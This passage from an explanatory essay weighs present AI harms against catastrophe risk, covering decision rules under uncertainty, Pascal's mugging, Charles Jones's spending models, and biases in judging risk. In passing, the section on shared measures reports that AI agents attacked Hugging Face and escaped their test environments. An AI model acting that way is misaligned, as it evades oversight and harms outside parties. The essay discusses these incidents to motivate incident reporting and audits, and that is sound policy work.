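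Suffering that doesn't kill anyone needs a different unit, such as steps on the Cantril ladder. Counting deaths in the same unit requires deciding which step is no better than not being alive. If it is step 0, a person at the world average of 5.44 who dies 40 years early loses 5.44 steps a year, or about 218 in total. The 16.4 million expected deaths would then be as bad as about 360 million people each living one step lower for ten years. If it is step 2, the equivalent falls to 230 million people.

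So AI could do as much expected harm by making one person in 23 somewhat less satisfied for a decade as by posing a 2% chance of a global catastrophe. Nobody has shown that AI is having this effect on satisfaction, but current surveys could easily miss it because it would lower the world's average satisfaction by only 0.04 points.

The comparison changes again for someone who cares about suffering but not about lost years of life. If each death left five people two steps lower for two years, their grief would add up to 20 steps, less than a tenth of the 218. This leaves out the pain of the people who died, which might be severe but short. Adding up steps also treats five people who each drop one step the same as one person who drops five. Anyone who thinks extreme misery should count for more would give more weight to the people at the bottom of the ladder, including some of the patients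 and families in the record of present harm.

### Rules for deciding

When people can't agree on the probabilities, they are in what decision theorists call deep uncertainty. Several rules for deciding in this situation are in common use. They can all be tried on the same example, a government that can choose between slow and rapid AI progress. (No real government has such a simple choice.)

The calculation above follows the rule of minimising expected harm. With the panel's figures, it favours slow progress, by 33 million deaths to 14 million. The rule always gives an answer, but here the answer depends on whether the true probability is above or below 0.8%, which nobody knows.

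Another rule is to ignore any probability below a cut-off. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which he thought was the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men don't normally worry about. The panel's 2% is far above that, but spread over 24 years it is only about a 1-in-440,000 chance on any given day. A government that applied Buffon's cut-off to each day's risk would always ignore the danger, yet would still face the full 2% over the whole period. The rule therefore needs a fixed period as well as a cut-off, and there is no obvious way to choose either.

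Under the precautionary principle, people should hold back from an activity that threatens irreversible disaster even if they can't establish how likely it is. Price supports a version of this with the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that institutions set the burden of proof according to which mistake is worse. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction from AI has to meet a very high standard of proof.

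In the example, the slow progress that precaution seems to favour still carries a 1% chance of a global catastrophe and leaves more people dying of malaria. A government could use the precautionary principle to justify caution about new drugs or about new weapons, and the principle provides no way to decide which should take priority.

Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology argues that the burden of proof should fall on the government. In their view, a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially if the limits would hurt some people much more than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from such models. This is a strong objection to severe restrictions based on one person's P(doom), but it is less convincing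 against mild ones. A state that waits until no reasonable person disagrees may also act too late.

A government could also use a range of probabilities instead of one. If credible estimates of the overall chance run from 0.1% to 10%, it can ask how much it would regret each choice. Allowing rapid progress would lead to 150 million more expected deaths than slow progress if the highest estimate was right (164 million minus 14 million). Choosing slow progress would lead to about 12 million more than rapid progress if the lowest estimate was right. A government that wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would choose slow progress.

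But this result depends almost entirely on the highest credible estimate, so the choice of which forecasters to treat as credible largely decides the policy. If that estimate were 1%, the largest regret from rapid progress would be less than 3 million deaths, and the same rule would favour rapid progress.

Industrial safety regulators instead set a limit on the risk that anyone may impose on others. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

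If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, a 2% chance of one means the average person has a 0.2% chance of dying in it by 2050, or about 1 in 12,000 a year, which is just within the limit. With rapid progress, the risk is about 1 in 4,800 a year, which is intolerable. With slow progress, it is about 1 in 24,000, which is tolerable if developers do what they reasonably can to reduce it. If the overall chance of catastrophe is only 0.1%, the risk at either speed falls in the middle range, and if the chance is 10%, the risk is intolerable at both.

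The British regulator has also suggested that, for a single major site such as a chemical plant, a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 a year of an accident killing at least 50 people is intolerable. LEAP's median expert gives a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, which is about 4% a year, or 200 times that limit. This comparison overstates AI's relative risk because it sets all the world's AI systems against one site, and because LEAP's event can also happen through $100 billion of damage without any deaths.

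IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the Delphi study. It says many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years "intolerable" and require it to be reduced. Such limits are attractive because a regulator can apply them without putting a value on the benefits of AI or on future generations. But the test is only as reliable as the risk estimate, and safety engineers can usually base theirs on failure records for parts such as pumps and valves, which have no equivalent for AI catastrophe.

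### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A common objection to weighing harms by their probability is that a tiny chance of a vast harm can dominate every decision. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. The man is almost sure the stranger is lying. But however small a probability he gives the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

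The same reasoning can apply to extinction. With 100 trillion future people at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction is worth as much as saving 100 lives. Someone with a far-fetched plan to save humanity could then claim money that would otherwise have saved 50 people from malaria, and nobody could ever show that the plan was useless.

Price accepts that this is a reasonable point, and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. But he thinks the point isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny". The panel's 2%, for example, is much higher than the risk of the house fires people insure against. At 2%, the calculation above gives millions of expected deaths, without counting people not yet born.

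Price's answer is a good one for the overall risk, but not always for a particular project. Even if the danger is 2%, a given research grant may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. The grant could still be worthwhile, as voting in a large election can be, but its supporters would need to explain why they think the chance is one in a billion and not one in a trillion. The answer also doesn't work for sceptics who put the risk itself at one in a million, as the least worried participant in the 2023 debate did.

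### What economists would spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to calculate how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's benefits and how much money people should spend on reducing that risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper that a journal published the following year, addresses the first question. Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone.

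In the model, the acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on how much extra money improves the lives of people who are already well off. If each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's well-being, the acceptable risk is 35%. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it is only 4.9%. In the second case, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of no more than 7.1%, because money can improve a life only up to a limit.

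Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to about 200 on average, the acceptable risk in the second case would rise from 4.9% to 29%. People would then be risking their lives for extra years as well as more money, and extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower Jones's limit. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when he discounts the future less, because extinction would destroy more that matters. If AI lengthens lives, the limit rises from about 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. So people who care about the distant future need not oppose taking risks with AI.

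Jones did not mean these numbers as advice. The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, and it counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, which many readers would reject. It also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra income would do more for them. Someone in Malawi and someone in California could therefore reasonably want AI to develop at different speeds.

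In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asked how much to spend on safety. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

How much to spend then depends on what the money can achieve. Jones's main case has these assumptions:

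- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction, and it would happen in ten years.
- Half of that risk can't be removed at any price.
- Spending equal to one year's national output would remove half of the rest.
- People who are not yet born count for nothing.

The best choice in this case is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States, that is more than $4 trillion a year. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share to 29.5% of output. Jones compares these shares with Covid, when Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened, though he adds that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

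Because the assumptions are so uncertain, he also ran the model 10 million times with random values, including an extinction risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

In Jones's main case, the risk is 1%, and eliminating all the removable risk would be worth 60% of a year's output. Jones multiplies 0.6 by 0.5, because spending a year's output would remove half of that risk, and by 10, for the ten years available, which gives 3. Under the model, spending is worthwhile only if this result is above 1. The result is proportional to the risk, so a risk of 0.1% would give 0.3 and justify no spending, and the threshold is a risk of about 0.3%.

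LEAP's forecasts lie on both sides of that line. The panel's 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity gives each person a 0.2% risk of death, which would justify no spending in Jones's model. Its 5% chance under rapid progress gives each person a 0.5% risk, which would justify spending 8.3% of output. The comparison is rough, since LEAP's risk is spread over 24 years and a catastrophe might kill far more than a tenth of humanity, but it shows that quoting the 15.8% alone would be misleading. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

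The assumption about what money can achieve is the weakest, because no one has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of extinction. The claim that 1% of output would be worth spending may still be right. But for the United States this would be nearly $300 billion a year, and AI safety researchers probably could not use that much money well at short notice.

### What effort can change

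A large harm doesn't justify much spending if nobody can reduce it. Charities that give out malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000, by common estimates, so a foundation with $1 billion could save about 200,000 people if the price stayed the same on that scale. To do as much good for people alive today by preventing a global catastrophe that would kill about 10% of them, the foundation would have to reduce the chance of one by about 0.024 percentage points, from 2% to 1.976%. Nobody would be able to tell whether the money had achieved that reduction, even though it sounds small for $1 billion.

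The experts in the Delphi study thought cost-effective measures would nearly halve the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, even with those measures, they put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of the 24 risks. The experts were not asked what the measures would cost, so their answers can't show where additional spending would do the most good.

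An advantage of working on present harms is that people can see whether the work succeeds. When OpenAI changed how its model answers people in crisis, it could test the new version against the old one. A bank that delays large transfers by a day can count the customers it saves from fraud. Being able to measure results is a reason to expect steady improvement, though it can also draw money towards whatever is easy to count.

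### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures reduce both kinds of harm, so people don't have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is before adopting them. One is a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, which could include deaths linked to chatbots and break-ins by AI agents. Officials would get a better count of present victims and learn how often agents escape. But OpenAI was slow to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a duty to report would work only if companies also had to look for incidents.

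An outside auditor with access to a company's records could similarly check both how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice and whether its agents have left their test environments. The two jobs need different skills, and a small team might do one badly, but the company would have to open its records only once. Price, who wants people to work on near and distant risks together, quotes two colleagues who warn that decisions about a technology now can heavily constrain people's later choices. A regulator set up to deal with deepfakes could already have legal powers and trained staff by the time something worse happened.

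Other measures might reduce the risk of catastrophe but would not relieve present suffering, and could add to it. A long pause in training more capable models would reduce the risk of losing control of them, but it would not help people whom today's models are harming, and it might delay treatments for disease. A ban on releasing models for download could make it harder to design a weapon, but it would also take cheap tools away from hospitals and small companies in poor countries. Scanning every private conversation for signs of a planned attack might stop a terrorist, but it would itself harm privacy. Skilled engineers also have limited time to divide between the two problems.

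Choices like these are hard to make without the calculation and the rules. It probably makes sense to adopt the shared measures first, because they are fairly cheap and would improve the estimates that the harder choices depend on.

### How people misjudge both kinds of harm

People who weigh these harms without a calculation make predictable mistakes, some of which favour present victims and some of which favour catastrophe.

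A story about one person usually moves people more than a statistic. In an experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more than twice as much money after reading about one hungry girl in Mali as after reading figures about millions of hungry people. The 16 million expected deaths are a statistic, whereas Adam Raine has a name, a face and parents who can speak for him. But films and detailed scenarios also tell vivid stories about extinction, while many present harms, such as a graduate earning 13% less, are dull and rarely become films.

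People are also insensitive to numbers. In an American survey from the early 1990s, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people think about human deaths in the same way, a disaster that kills 820 million will seem hardly worse than one that kills 8 million, and they will do too little about the larger one. But people are just as insensitive to differences between small probabilities. If a 0.1% chance of catastrophe feels much like a 2% chance, they may worry about the 0.1% chance twenty times more than they should.

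Whether people overrate or underrate rare events seems to depend on how they learn about them. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a rare outcome too much weight when they read a description of the odds, and too little when they learned the odds by trying the gamble, often because the rare outcome never came up. Someone who reads about AI risk every day is mostly learning from descriptions, while someone who has used a chatbot for four years without trouble is learning from experience and may come to feel that a catastrophe is impossible because it has never happened.

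Concentrating on AI could also lead people to neglect other dangers. Harford complains that AI companies have distracted the public from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and suggests that the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching while they are busy with something else. In LEAP's forecasts, causes other than AI account for roughly half the risk of a global catastrophe by 2050.

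One way to catch these mistakes is to change the numbers and see whether the decision changes. A minister is ignoring the scale of the harm if they would spend the same amount to prevent a disaster whether it would kill 82 million people or 820 million, or the same total amount on helping fraud victims whether there were 10,000 of them or a million.
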